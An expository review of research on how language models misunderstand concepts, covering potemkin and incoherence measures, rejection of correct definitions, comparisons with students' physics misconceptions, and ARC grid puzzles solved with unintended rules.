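A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but wrong idea of it, like a person who believes a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, or it might have no stable idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate conversation, they then showed each model its own examples and asked whether they were instances of the concept. A model contradicts itself if it offers "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, or near-rhyme, and later denies that they are one.

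The incoherence score is the share of such contradictions, doubled so that random guessing again scores 1. Someone who consistently believes in 5-8-5 would score 0, because the test measures only whether answers are consistent with each other. The next table shows these scores beside the results of another automatic test, explained below.

| Model | Incoherence | Automated potemkin rate |
|---|---|---|
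| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The average incoherence score is 0.22, so models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for much of this. The other seven models average about 0.11, or one contradiction in every 19 examples. On game theory, Claude's verdicts matched its own examples slightly less often than expected by chance.

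Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting representations of the same idea. This is one explanation, but a contradiction can also arise because producing an example is harder than checking it. Someone who writes a haiku quickly may notice on rereading that the second line has six syllables, but this doesn't mean they have two concepts of a haiku. A model without a reasoning stage has to give its first draft as its answer. A reasoning model can draft and check before it answers, which may be why the three reasoning models in the table have low scores.

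### What the "lower bound" bounds

The automated potemkin rate comes from a more general procedure. A model first answers a question from MMLU. If it answers correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades all these answers in separate conversations. Each original answer it rejects and each altered answer it accepts counts as a potemkin. This happened 31% of the time on average, and the potemkin rate is twice that share, or 0.62.

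Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the true rate. If a model rejects its own answer, they reason, either the answer or the grading was wrong, and in both cases the model has misunderstood something. If it accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the misunderstanding, so the true rate can only be higher. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers, one on the father's side and the other on the mother's, were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then graded that answer as wrong.

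The reasoning is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper makes. It shows that the share of disagreements before doubling, 31%, is a minimum for how often the models go wrong. Doubling that share may be a fair way to compare models with guessing, but the doubled figure is no longer a minimum.

Many of the disagreements may also have nothing to do with the concept. The grading prompt requires answers to be completely correct, including the reasoning, so one arithmetic slip is enough for a rejection. The model wrote the questions, so some may be ambiguous. In the altered answers, the model may have failed to insert a real error, or the grader may have missed a small one.

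A grader that called every answer correct would be right about the sound original answers and wrong about the altered ones, so its rate would be close to 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of 0.86 could therefore reflect lenient grading more than confusion about 86% of what it was asked.

The procedure also uses a single multiple-choice question as its keystone. A model can get such a question right a quarter of the time by guessing, and the experiments in which models saw only the options show that it can beat that rate without reading the question. Even a person's correct answer to one such question would be weak evidence of understanding.

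The table's two columns, the automated rate and the incoherence score, are both meant to measure how often a model contradicts itself about a concept. If both tests are valid, they should rank the models in roughly the same order. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest automated rate and nearly the highest incoherence score, while Gemini has the highest automated rate and one of the lower incoherence scores. This suggests that at least one of the tests is measuring something else.

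This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that the reasoning models are more coherent but no less prone to potemkins. Their average incoherence score is 0.07, against 0.30 for the other six models, but the two groups have almost the same average automated rate, 0.61 and 0.62. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the best pair to compare, because they come from the same developer and R1 is built on V3's base model. R1 is more coherent, but its automated rate is higher (0.50 against 0.38). On the benchmark, it was better at classification and worse at editing. Reasoning may remove careless contradictions but leave wrong ideas in place. It is equally possible that a model that reasons for longer grades its own work more strictly.

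### Newer models are not always more coherent

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a later study of coherence by one of the same researchers and a new co-author, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from medicine, finance and other fields. As before, each model produced something and then judged it in a separate conversation. The study did not repeat the comparison of definitions with applications, so the potemkin rates of 0.55 and 0.40 are weak evidence about current models. PotARCin, a later benchmark, tests for the same kind of gap in grid puzzles.

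Mancoridis and Hitzig report agreement instead of contradiction, and correct it for chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes/no judgement, chance agreement is one half, and the adjusted figure equals 1 minus the earlier incoherence score, so the new results can be compared with the old ones. Adjusted agreement was 0.89 when models had written valid examples of a concept and 0.67 when they had written invalid ones. The average, 0.78, corresponds to an incoherence score of 0.22, the same as in 2025. The concepts were different, so models may have improved, but the results give no sign that the problem has gone away.

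Scores varied widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.96 on valid examples and 0.91 on invalid ones, while the later GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44. The negative score means it usually accepted examples it had itself written as invalid. Each score is based on few questions, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may not mean much.

In another of their tests, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the right answer, and then answer it. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, where 0 is chance. Either the models failed to make the other options wrong, or they avoided the option they had just made correct. The second explanation would fit other researchers' finding that models tend to avoid "None of the above" on ordinary exams.

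The researchers took a collection of realistic medical cases in which language models had made errors, each confirmed by a physician, and measured how often each of the ten models repeated those errors. Their main result was that the more coherent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for differences in benchmark scores. Ten models are too few to show much about why, and the models may have differed in other ways that the benchmark scores don't capture. But the result does rule out using coherence as a proxy for correctness.

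The haiku table makes this less surprising. The person who believes a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables is consistent and gets every row wrong. One well-chosen question exposes the error, and the same should be true of a model with a stable wrong idea. A model that gives one verdict when it writes and another when it judges is harder to examine, because a right answer to one form of a question is weak evidence that it will answer another form correctly.

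### Correct definitions that models reject

Models seem much less reliable at judging definitions than at writing them, although a keystone test treats the definition as the easy part. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. They falsified some by removing a phrase. For example, the standard defines a hyperparameter as a variable that fixes the structure "of a neural network" and how it is trained, and the false version omits the quoted words. In others they replaced important words with related ones, such as "knowledge" with "aspects". They then asked models whether each definition was correct.

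They expected models to recognise nearly all the correct definitions, which were probably in the training data, and to be fooled by many of the false ones. With one partial exception, they found the opposite.

| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Falsified definitions rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 66% |
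| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 65% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 56% |

A model that rejected every definition would score 100% on the falsified ones and average 50% overall. Most of these models come close to that. GPT-5.2 without reasoning has the best score on falsified definitions mainly because it rejects nearly everything. Opus 4.6 was the only model to accept most of the correct definitions, but also the only one to accept many falsified ones (37.0%).

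Ejaz and colleagues read a sample of the explanations and found that when models rejected a correct definition, they usually cited a fault it didn't have. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was an exception. Its criticisms were accurate in 62% of the sampled cases, but it held the definition to a stricter standard than necessary.

The researchers conclude that models have only a superficial grasp of how the terms relate to one another, though they concede that a general tendency to reject definitions could explain the results instead. The question may encourage this tendency, since people rarely ask whether a definition is correct unless they doubt it. The researchers tried only one wording. As printed, their prompt has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the term really was left out, the models had no information about what each text was supposed to define, and rejecting a vague one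 would be sensible.

Whatever its cause, the tendency matters for any experiment in which a model grades itself, including the one that produces the automated potemkin rate, because a model that finds imaginary faults in a published standard may well find them in its own correct answers. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the task, since Mistral Large accepted its own bad examples.

Some of the falsified definitions are arguably still correct. One says that in a "conversational" system "the interaction resembles a human dialog", with the words "between the user and the system" removed. Of the 69 falsified definitions that no model caught, 62 had lost a phrase in this way and seven had a word replaced. Opus 4.6 caught 83.2% of the definitions with a replaced word but 48.4% of those with a missing phrase.

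The models' explanations show why they missed some of the omissions. Demand paging moves pages of data from auxiliary storage to main storage only when a program needs them. The falsified definition left out "to main storage", but Opus 4.6 accepted it while explaining that the pages are loaded into main memory. GPT-5.2 did the same with standby redundancy, in which spare parts stay idle until a primary part fails. The falsified definition didn't say what had to fail, and GPT-5.2 mentioned the primary part in its explanation without noting that the definition had left it out.

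These errors are nearly the reverse of a potemkin. GPT-4o stated the rule for a rhyme scheme and then broke it, while these models had learned the full rule so well that they treated a sentence missing part of it as if it were complete. Someone who knows the subject might easily make the same mistake. Ejaz and colleagues say that people would probably also find the omission in "conversational" hard to spot, but they tested only models.

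## Model errors compared with students' misconceptions

The keystone argument depends on whether language models make the same mistakes as people, and physics teachers have unusually good records of people's mistakes. Since the early 1980s, researchers have studied how students explain the motion of thrown, falling and colliding objects, and have repeatedly found the same few wrong ideas.

Researchers use findings about students' misconceptions to write concept inventories, multiple-choice tests whose wrong options correspond to those misconceptions. *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* (Kieser, Wulff and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Researchers interview students, ask them open-ended questions, turn the results into answer options, interview more students to check that the options work, and then try the test on a few hundred people.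 A wrong answer then gives the teacher a good idea of what the student believes. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory of 1992, which has 30 questions in its revised form.

### One belief, several wrong answers

In *Model Analysis*, Bao and Redish reprint a question from the inventory in which a boy throws a steel ball straight up. Students must say which forces act on the ball after it leaves the boy's hand, ignoring air resistance. The right answer is gravity alone. Three of the four distractors add an upward force that gradually weakens. They are meant for students who believe that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving, and therefore that something must be pushing the ball up while it rises.

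That belief is about the world, so it also predicts wrong answers to other questions.

| Situation | Right answer | Answer the belief predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A ball rises after leaving the hand | Only gravity acts on it | An upward force acts on it too |
| An object moves in a circle at a steady speed | No force acts in the direction of motion | A force pushes it along the circle |
| An elevator rises at a constant speed | The cable pulls up as hard as gravity pulls down | The cable pulls harder than gravity |

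Bao and Redish used five of the inventory's questions to measure this belief in 778 students, most of them studying engineering. Before the course, just under 70% of the answers fitted the belief and 27% fitted Newton's laws. After conventional teaching, the figures were 50% and 46%. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Wells, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) looked for wrong answers that tended to occur together in the tests of about 4,500 students, and found nine such groups before instruction. Most matched a misconception the inventory's designers had in mind, and the others came from sets of questions that share a scenario.

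Unlike a misconception, a shortcut such as "choose the longest option" implies nothing about balls or elevators, and it gives no answer without a list of options. On the question about the steel ball, the longest option happens to be one of the three with an upward force, so someone who always chose the longest option would give the same wrong answer as a student with the misconception. A single answer isn't enough to tell the two apart, but shortening that option or asking about the elevator probably would be.

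Students are less consistent than this contrast suggests. Bao and Redish describe an experiment by Steinberg and Sabella, who asked students two equivalent questions. When asked about a metal sphere on a platform moving down at a constant speed, 90% correctly answered that the forces balance. When asked about an elevator moving up, only 54% did, and 36% chose the answer that the belief predicts. Bao and Redish conclude that a student can have both the right idea and the wrong one, and that the setting determines which one the student uses. Some researchers doubt that there is a single belief and think that students assemble an answer from many small pieces of knowledge. Either way, an error that appears in one version of a question but not in another could still be the kind that people make.

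### Early chatbots made some of the students' mistakes

The first tests of ChatGPT on the inventory found mistakes that are common among beginners. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the January 2023 version the questions with the pictures described in words, and it got 18 of 30 right. More than once it answered that an object immediately moves in the direction of a push, regardless of how it was already moving. It also answered that an active object exerts a greater force than a passive one. ChatGPT gave the same answer to a reworked version of one question, so at least that answer didn't depend on the scenario or the order of the options, which Kortemeyer had changed.

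Kortemeyer lists all 30 of ChatGPT's answers, which were no more consistent than the students'. ChatGPT correctly answered that a small car and the truck it is pushing exert equal forces on each other, which contradicts the idea that the active object exerts more force. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt found in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* that ChatGPT's answers to physics and chemistry questions fitted an accurate understanding of the theory but were often wrong about the particular system, with many of the same misconceptions as students.

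Most of these errors soon disappeared. By April 2023, *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (West, 2023) had reported a much higher score for GPT-4 on the same inventory. Some of the improvement could be due to contamination, because the questions and answers had been online for years.

### Errors copied from what people write

A model trained to predict human writing is likely to learn popular mistakes. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA to measure this, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a typical wrong answer is that you may get arthritis. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Within a family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful, although they did better on ordinary trivia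 questions with similar wording. One would expect this if the larger models had learned the popular falsehoods more thoroughly.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because Lin and colleagues wrote many of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 and discarding most of those it reliably got right. The benchmark has also become a worse test of misconceptions over time. Its questions have been public since 2021, and Chandak and colleagues found that the answers in its second version can often be guessed from the options alone. A model could score highly today because it has shed the misconceptions, or because it recognises the questions or the style of the true answers.

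People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, they may accept "All birds lay eggs, penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds" because the conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. The same reasoning would make crocodiles birds. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in large language models. Like people, the models also did better on a well-known card puzzle when its rule described a realistic situation than when the rule was arbitrary.

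Judging an argument by its conclusion works fairly well in everyday life, where good arguments and true conclusions often go together. It fails when a test deliberately separates them. People and models can therefore make the same error because both rely on this regularity, even if they do so in quite different ways. Both studies show which errors models could pick up from text, but they predate ChatGPT and don't show which of those errors models still make.

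### How often models choose the students' favourite

A more systematic comparison needs many questions and a record of how many students chose each option. In *Do LLMs make mistakes like students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) used 3,202 questions with such records to test LLaMA and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

They first compared the probability that a model gave each wrong option with the share of students who chose it. The correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 when they used the probability of the option's letter, and between 0.13 and 0.18 when they used the probability of its text. These correlations are weak to moderate. At 0.37, the models' probabilities account for about 14% of the variation in the students' choices.

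They then looked only at the questions that a model got wrong. The model chose the students' most common wrong answer in about 49% to 59% of these cases, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among three distractors. These rates would result if the model always chose that answer for a quarter to two fifths of its errors and chose at random for the rest.

Their alignment score also gives partial credit when a model chooses a wrong answer that is popular with students but not the most popular. The score is the share of students who chose the model's answer divided by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. If 20% of students chose the same wrong answer as the model and 30% chose the most popular one, the score is 20/30, or 0.67. A model that always chose the most popular wrong answer would score 1.

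Beating blind choice is a low standard, but expecting a model to pick the favourite 100% of the time is unreasonable, because students don't all choose it either. Suppose the third distractor in this example attracted 10% of students. Then 60% of the students got the question wrong, and only half of those chose the favourite. On questions like this, a model that picks the favourite 49% to 59% of the time agrees with the students about as well as another student would.

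This study reports partial alignment between models' errors and students' errors, though Yeltekin (2026), in *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, cites it as finding none. Partial alignment doesn't establish that the models have the students' misconceptions. Models and students can choose the same wrong answer because it closely resembles the right one, or because it is the only plausible distractor.

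### Newer models on an inventory they had not seen

Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues avoided contamination by using a new test in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026). Its 21 questions cover relative motion, such as how a falling ball looks from a moving train. None had appeared online when the researchers tested the models. They gave each model every question 30 times, as a picture of the printed page. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning turned off, 73%. First-year physics students averaged 62%.

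The models rarely chose the distractors that were most popular with students. On one question, 40% of the students chose the same wrong answer, while none of the three models made a mistake. Tufino and colleagues also list the most common wrong answer of each model and of the students for every question. A model made errors on a question in 20 cases. In seven of these (35%), its most common wrong answer was also the students', which is about the rate expected from choosing at random among three distractors. In most of those seven cases, the model made the error only occasionally. In the nine cases where a model chose the same wrong answer at least 40% of the time, that answer was never the students' most common one.

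The clearest example is a question about a drone that flies straight across a river while Alice passes in a boat. Relative to Alice, the drone moves both across the river and backwards, so its speed relative to her is greater than its speed as seen from the bridge. About 84% of the students got this right. In all 30 attempts, GPT-5.2 answered that this couldn't be determined without knowing the speeds. Its written explanations show that it misread the drawing. They described the drone as flying partly along the river, then applied the physics correctly to that path. GPT-5.2 answered other questions about relative velocity correctly almost every time, so it evidently didn't have a general misconception.

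A single word caused another of GPT-5.2's errors. The English translation of one question used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity, and GPT-5.2 got the question wrong 97% of the time. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", it answered correctly 80% of the time. Students had little trouble with this question, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the original Italian phrase doesn't have the special meaning.

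Other studies also find that models are particularly weak on questions with pictures. In *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a large collection of physics inventories. The model answered 81% of the text-only questions correctly and 49% of those that required a picture. In *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026), three models averaged 96% on text-only physics questions and between 64% and 89% on questions with images.

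Tufino and colleagues also claim that models concentrate their errors on one wrong option while students spread theirs out. This is harder to accept because they compare one model answering 30 times with 267 different people. One student who answered the same question 30 times might be just as repetitive. Their statistical test also measures the spread of all answers, right and wrong, so a model that is nearly always right will look concentrated however its errors are distributed. Kortemeyer and colleagues provide better evidence that the errors are at least systematic. When GPT-4o got a question wrong on all three attempts, it chose the same wrong option each time in 53% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from random choice among four distractors. They didn't test whether students also prefer that option.

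Benchmarks sometimes wrongly count the strongest models' answers as errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts examine answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong, and attributed 63% of the cases to faults in the benchmarks. Anyone comparing these models' mistakes with people's would first have to check the answer key.

### Imitating a misconception on request

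A physics teacher can predict what a student with a misconception will answer without sharing the misconception, and current models can do something similar. Yeltekin took 30 documented misconceptions about the programming language Python and had Claude Fable 5 write two questions for each, one multiple-choice and one true/false. In one question, a program first checks whether a list is empty and checks the first item only if it isn't. When the list is empty, Python stops after the first check, so the program runs without an error. A beginner who thinks that Python always carries out both checks will expect an error.

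All six models from Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 60 questions correctly. Yeltekin then described the relevant misconception to each model and asked it to answer as if it had that misconception. Claude Opus 5 gave the answer the misconception predicts on 96.7% of the questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 95%. When shown a wrong answer and a list of all 30 misconceptions, Claude Opus 5 identified the misconception behind the answer 96.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 98.3% of the time.

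The true/false half of the imitation task is easier than it looks. The wrong answer is always the one that the misconception predicts, so a model that knows the right answer only has to reverse it. But Opus 5 scored 96.7% overall, so it missed at most two of the multiple-choice questions, where reversing the answer is not enough.

Yeltekin also reports that models with extra training on code tend to revert to the correct answer because they have seen so much correct code. The figures support this for one of three pairs of models. Qwen3-coder followed the misconception on 45% of questions, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary Qwen3. The gap was small between the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, and in the 7-billion-parameter pair the coding model imitated beginners better, at 53.4% against 38.3%.

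These models can represent a misconception, meaning they can describe it, recognise it and work out its consequences. A model holds a misconception if it gives the wrong answer without being asked to, and does so on other questions where the same belief applies. By that standard, the six commercial models showed no sign of holding any of the 30 misconceptions. A human error therefore doesn't belong in F_l, the set of models' own interpretations, just because models can imitate it on request.

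When models are asked to imitate students' errors, they also tend to start from a correct solution, which a student who makes the error doesn't have. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 to write distractors for 429 school mathematics questions. In more than 90% of the reasoning traces, the model first solved the problem correctly. It then usually went back and inserted a mistake at one step. To simplify (6 + 9m)/3, for example, it might work out the right answer, 2 + 3m, and then divide only the 6 by 3 to get 2 + 9m.

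Models seem better at working out the answer a given mistake leads to than at predicting which mistakes students make. When Zengaffinen and colleagues named an error, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced an answer consistent with it 92% of the time. When the models had to come up with the errors themselves, their distractors included about 52% of those written by experts. Other distractors could also be reasonable, so the second figure only roughly measures how well the models predict student errors. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) found that models could write mathematically sensible distractors but didn't fully anticipate common student errors.

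Kieser and colleagues saw a similar limit in GPT-4. When they told it to answer the Force Concept Inventory as a student with a particular misconception, its answers varied and resembled those of real students in some respects. Its answers didn't vary at all when they told it only what kind of student to be.

### Why the errors would differ

The errors of older models overlapped substantially with human errors. In newer models this overlap had largely disappeared, at least on the relative-motion test. Both the overlap and its decline have plausible explanations, but none of these studies tested them by training models in different ways.

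Students get their wrong ideas about force partly from experience. A box on the floor stops as soon as someone stops pushing it, so students naturally conclude that motion needs a continuing push. Kieser and colleagues add that everyday language encourages such ideas. A language model has no experience of pushing boxes, but its training text includes this everyday language, which could be enough to produce the errors that Kortemeyer found in early ChatGPT. The training text also includes textbooks that correct the misconception and research papers that describe it as a mistake. That would help to explain why later models can state the misconception and avoid it.

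Models may also make some errors that people don't because they lack bodily experience. Someone who has stood on a bridge can easily picture a drone crossing the river below. But Gemini 3 Flash answered the drone question correctly 93% of the time, so a model doesn't need a body to get it right.

Training by reward probably also affects which errors models make. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding final answers that match a known correct one. A common human misconception produces wrong answers to many questions, so this training should tend to remove it. The training should do little to remove a quirk that affects only one kind of drawing, and it rewards shortcuts that work on the training questions. The remaining errors would then be the ones that the training didn't penalise, and there is no particular reason to expect them to match students' errors.

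If so, a test designed to find students' misconceptions will miss many of the models' own. Kortemeyer and colleagues suggest developing assessments specifically for the AI systems used in education. But an inventory of model errors would need frequent revision. Google released the version of Gemini 3 Pro that Tufino and colleagues tested and withdrew it less than four months later.

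## Grid puzzles solved by rules the designers did not intend

A right answer usually doesn't show how the test-taker reached it, because many methods can lead to the same answer. Researchers can get around this by asking the test-taker to state the rule as well as apply it. A group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with coloured grid puzzles, which had become one of the best-known tests of reasoning in AI models.

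### How the puzzles work

The puzzles follow the format of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the result cell by cell. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

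Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, explain that every task has its own logic, so nobody should be able to prepare for it. The solver needs only "core knowledge" that children typically have before the age of four, such as the idea of an object, small numbers and simple geometry. The format also rules out many shortcuts that work on other tests, because a solver has no answer options to compare and almost no chance of guessing a whole grid.

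A few examples never fully determine a rule, because other rules will fit them too. ARC relies on solvers to prefer the simple rule that a person would see.

ARC's tasks also mix many ideas, so solving one is weak evidence that a solver has any particular concept. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten fairly easy tasks for each, with three test grids per task (480 in total). They varied the tasks to guard against shortcuts, since a trick that works on one task about sameness is unlikely to work on the other nine. They admit that a few tasks are ambiguous and that a few can be solved by shortcuts, such as copying the input unchanged.

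People see the grids as pictures, but language models normally receive them as numbers. In ARC's code, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red, so the row "2 1 0 1" means red, blue, black, blue. The numbers are arbitrary labels, but unlike colours they can be larger or smaller, odd or even. Any of these properties may correlate by chance with the right answer in two or three examples.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

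*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasoning models on the 480 items: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models had to return both the output grid and a rule in plain English. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished data from the original ConceptARC study, in which people described their solution after getting an item right.

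Members of the team then read the rules and classified each as intended, unintended or incorrect. An intended rule fits the examples and captures the designers' concept. An unintended rule fits the examples without capturing that concept, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples.

In one task, the input contains several shapes, and the solver should remove the top and bottom ones. A human participant and Claude both wrote almost exactly this rule. Gemini's rule was instead to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong output for the test grid. o3's rule, to remove every shape of the smallest size, did not fit the examples.

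Unintended rules can also give the right output. In another task, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule used the numbers that represent the colours. It took the numbers that occur least often, put them in ascending order and returned the second smallest. For the row 2, 5, 8, this gives 5, which is the middle number. For 5, 2, 8, it still gives 5, although the middle number is 2. Someone looking at the picture would have no reason to think of this rule, because colours have no numerical order.

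With medium reasoning effort, o3 solved 77.1% of the items, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%, while people solved 73% on their first attempt. Claude would have scored 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format had counted. The main comparison of rules comes from a second round, in which the models could also write and run Python code.

| | Items solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Could not be classified |
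|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are shares of the correct outputs. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Unintended rules account for most of the difference between people and both o3 and Gemini. An incorrect rule may just be a bad description of a good solution, and people gave incorrect rules nearly as often as o3 did.

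### What the unintended rules cost

The unintended rules vary a good deal in how far they depend on accidents of the examples.

- In a task about what lies above what, o3 picked out cells by "the largest non-zero colour". The colour that mattered happened to have the higher number in both examples.
- In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape of the stack to be the one that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it.
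- In a task about completing a shape, o3's rule deleted the most common colour. In every example, this was the grey of a template that the solver should have used as a guide.
- In a task about inside and outside, Gemini erased magenta cells if they touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid.

Only the first of these uses the number codes. The last is arguably close to the intended concept, since being outside something means roughly that a path leads away from it without crossing a wall. But the rule Gemini stated would fail on a solid magenta block three cells wide, because the middle cell touches no black.

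Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules wrong, because they fit the examples, but judging by their detailed figures, these rules often fail on the test grid. When o3 stated the intended rule, its output was correct about 96% of the time, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures were 95% and 54%. Some of this gap may arise because models state stranger rules on harder tasks.

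Nearly half of the answers that models reach by unintended rules are therefore already marked wrong in the ordinary score, unlike on a test such as SNLI, where the clues in the hypotheses mostly pointed to the right answer. The models still get credit for the rest. If only items solved with an intended rule counted, o3 would score 55% and Gemini and Claude 44% each. People would score between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the rules that the researchers couldn't classify were intended.

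### How far the comparison with people holds

The unclassifiable rules are a serious gap in the human data. They make up about 19% of people's correct outputs, so the 7% share for unintended and incorrect rules is a minimum. If all the unclassifiable cases involved shortcuts, that share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since many of these participants probably wrote something vague or nothing.

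People and models also worked from different material. People saw no numbers, so they couldn't sort shapes by colour number. Beger and colleagues concede that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they had to read the grids as digits, and that nobody has tested this. They respond that earlier claims about models' humanlike reasoning relied on scores from the same numerical version. This is a fair reply to those claims, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

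Classifying the rules also took judgement. When four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on 84.8% of them on average. Disagreement on this scale could shift the percentages somewhat, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3% and 21%.

Showing that a model used the rule it stated is harder. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid the model produced, and it did in more than 90% of cases for every model. This check matters most when an unintended rule gives the correct output, but the intended rule then gives the same output, so we can't tell from the grid which one the model followed. Wrong outputs are better evidence. More than half of o3's wrong outputs in text came with an unintended rule, and since its rules and grids nearly always matched, it was evidently making the mistakes that those rules predict.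 *PotARCin* (2026) also tests whether a model can use its stated rule in several other ways.

The rule a model states in a single run is also a poor measure of what it can do. When the researchers ran 48 of the items three times, the overall percentages hardly changed, but each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only 54% to 56% of the items. Across four runs on the numerical version, which varied the amount of reasoning and access to Python, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the items. It could apparently find the designers' concept in most tasks but didn't reliably choose it over the alternatives.

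### People also settle for rules that nearly fit

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to the original ARC tasks and found more similarity between people and models. For each task, they started with a short program that solves it. A language model then proposed small changes to the program, and the researchers kept any changed version that exactly reproduced a particular wrong answer. The changed programs reproduced about half of people's wrong answers and 51% to 63% of the models'.

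In one task, every shape should turn blue except the odd one out, which should turn red. People's most common wrong answer fits a simpler rule, that the rightmost shape turns red. This shortcut works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

Of the human errors that the programs reproduced, about 21% came from rules that fitted only some of the examples. The share was about 40% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model in the study. Rules that fitted every example and still gave the wrong output were rare, at 1.7% for people and 6.7% for Qwen. These rules most closely match the unintended ones that Beger and colleagues describe.

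Classifiers trained to tell human errors from machine errors did little better than chance when the model was more accurate than people. However, people and models tended to fail on different tasks. Success rates on individual tasks correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. The method leaves out the half of the errors that a few changes to the correct program can't reproduce, and people and models may differ most in the stranger errors among them.

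### The same puzzles as pictures

When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of numbers, scores fell sharply. o3 solved 5.6% of the items without Python and 29.2% with it, probably because it could use code to measure the image. Gemini and Claude solved less than 7% with or without Python.

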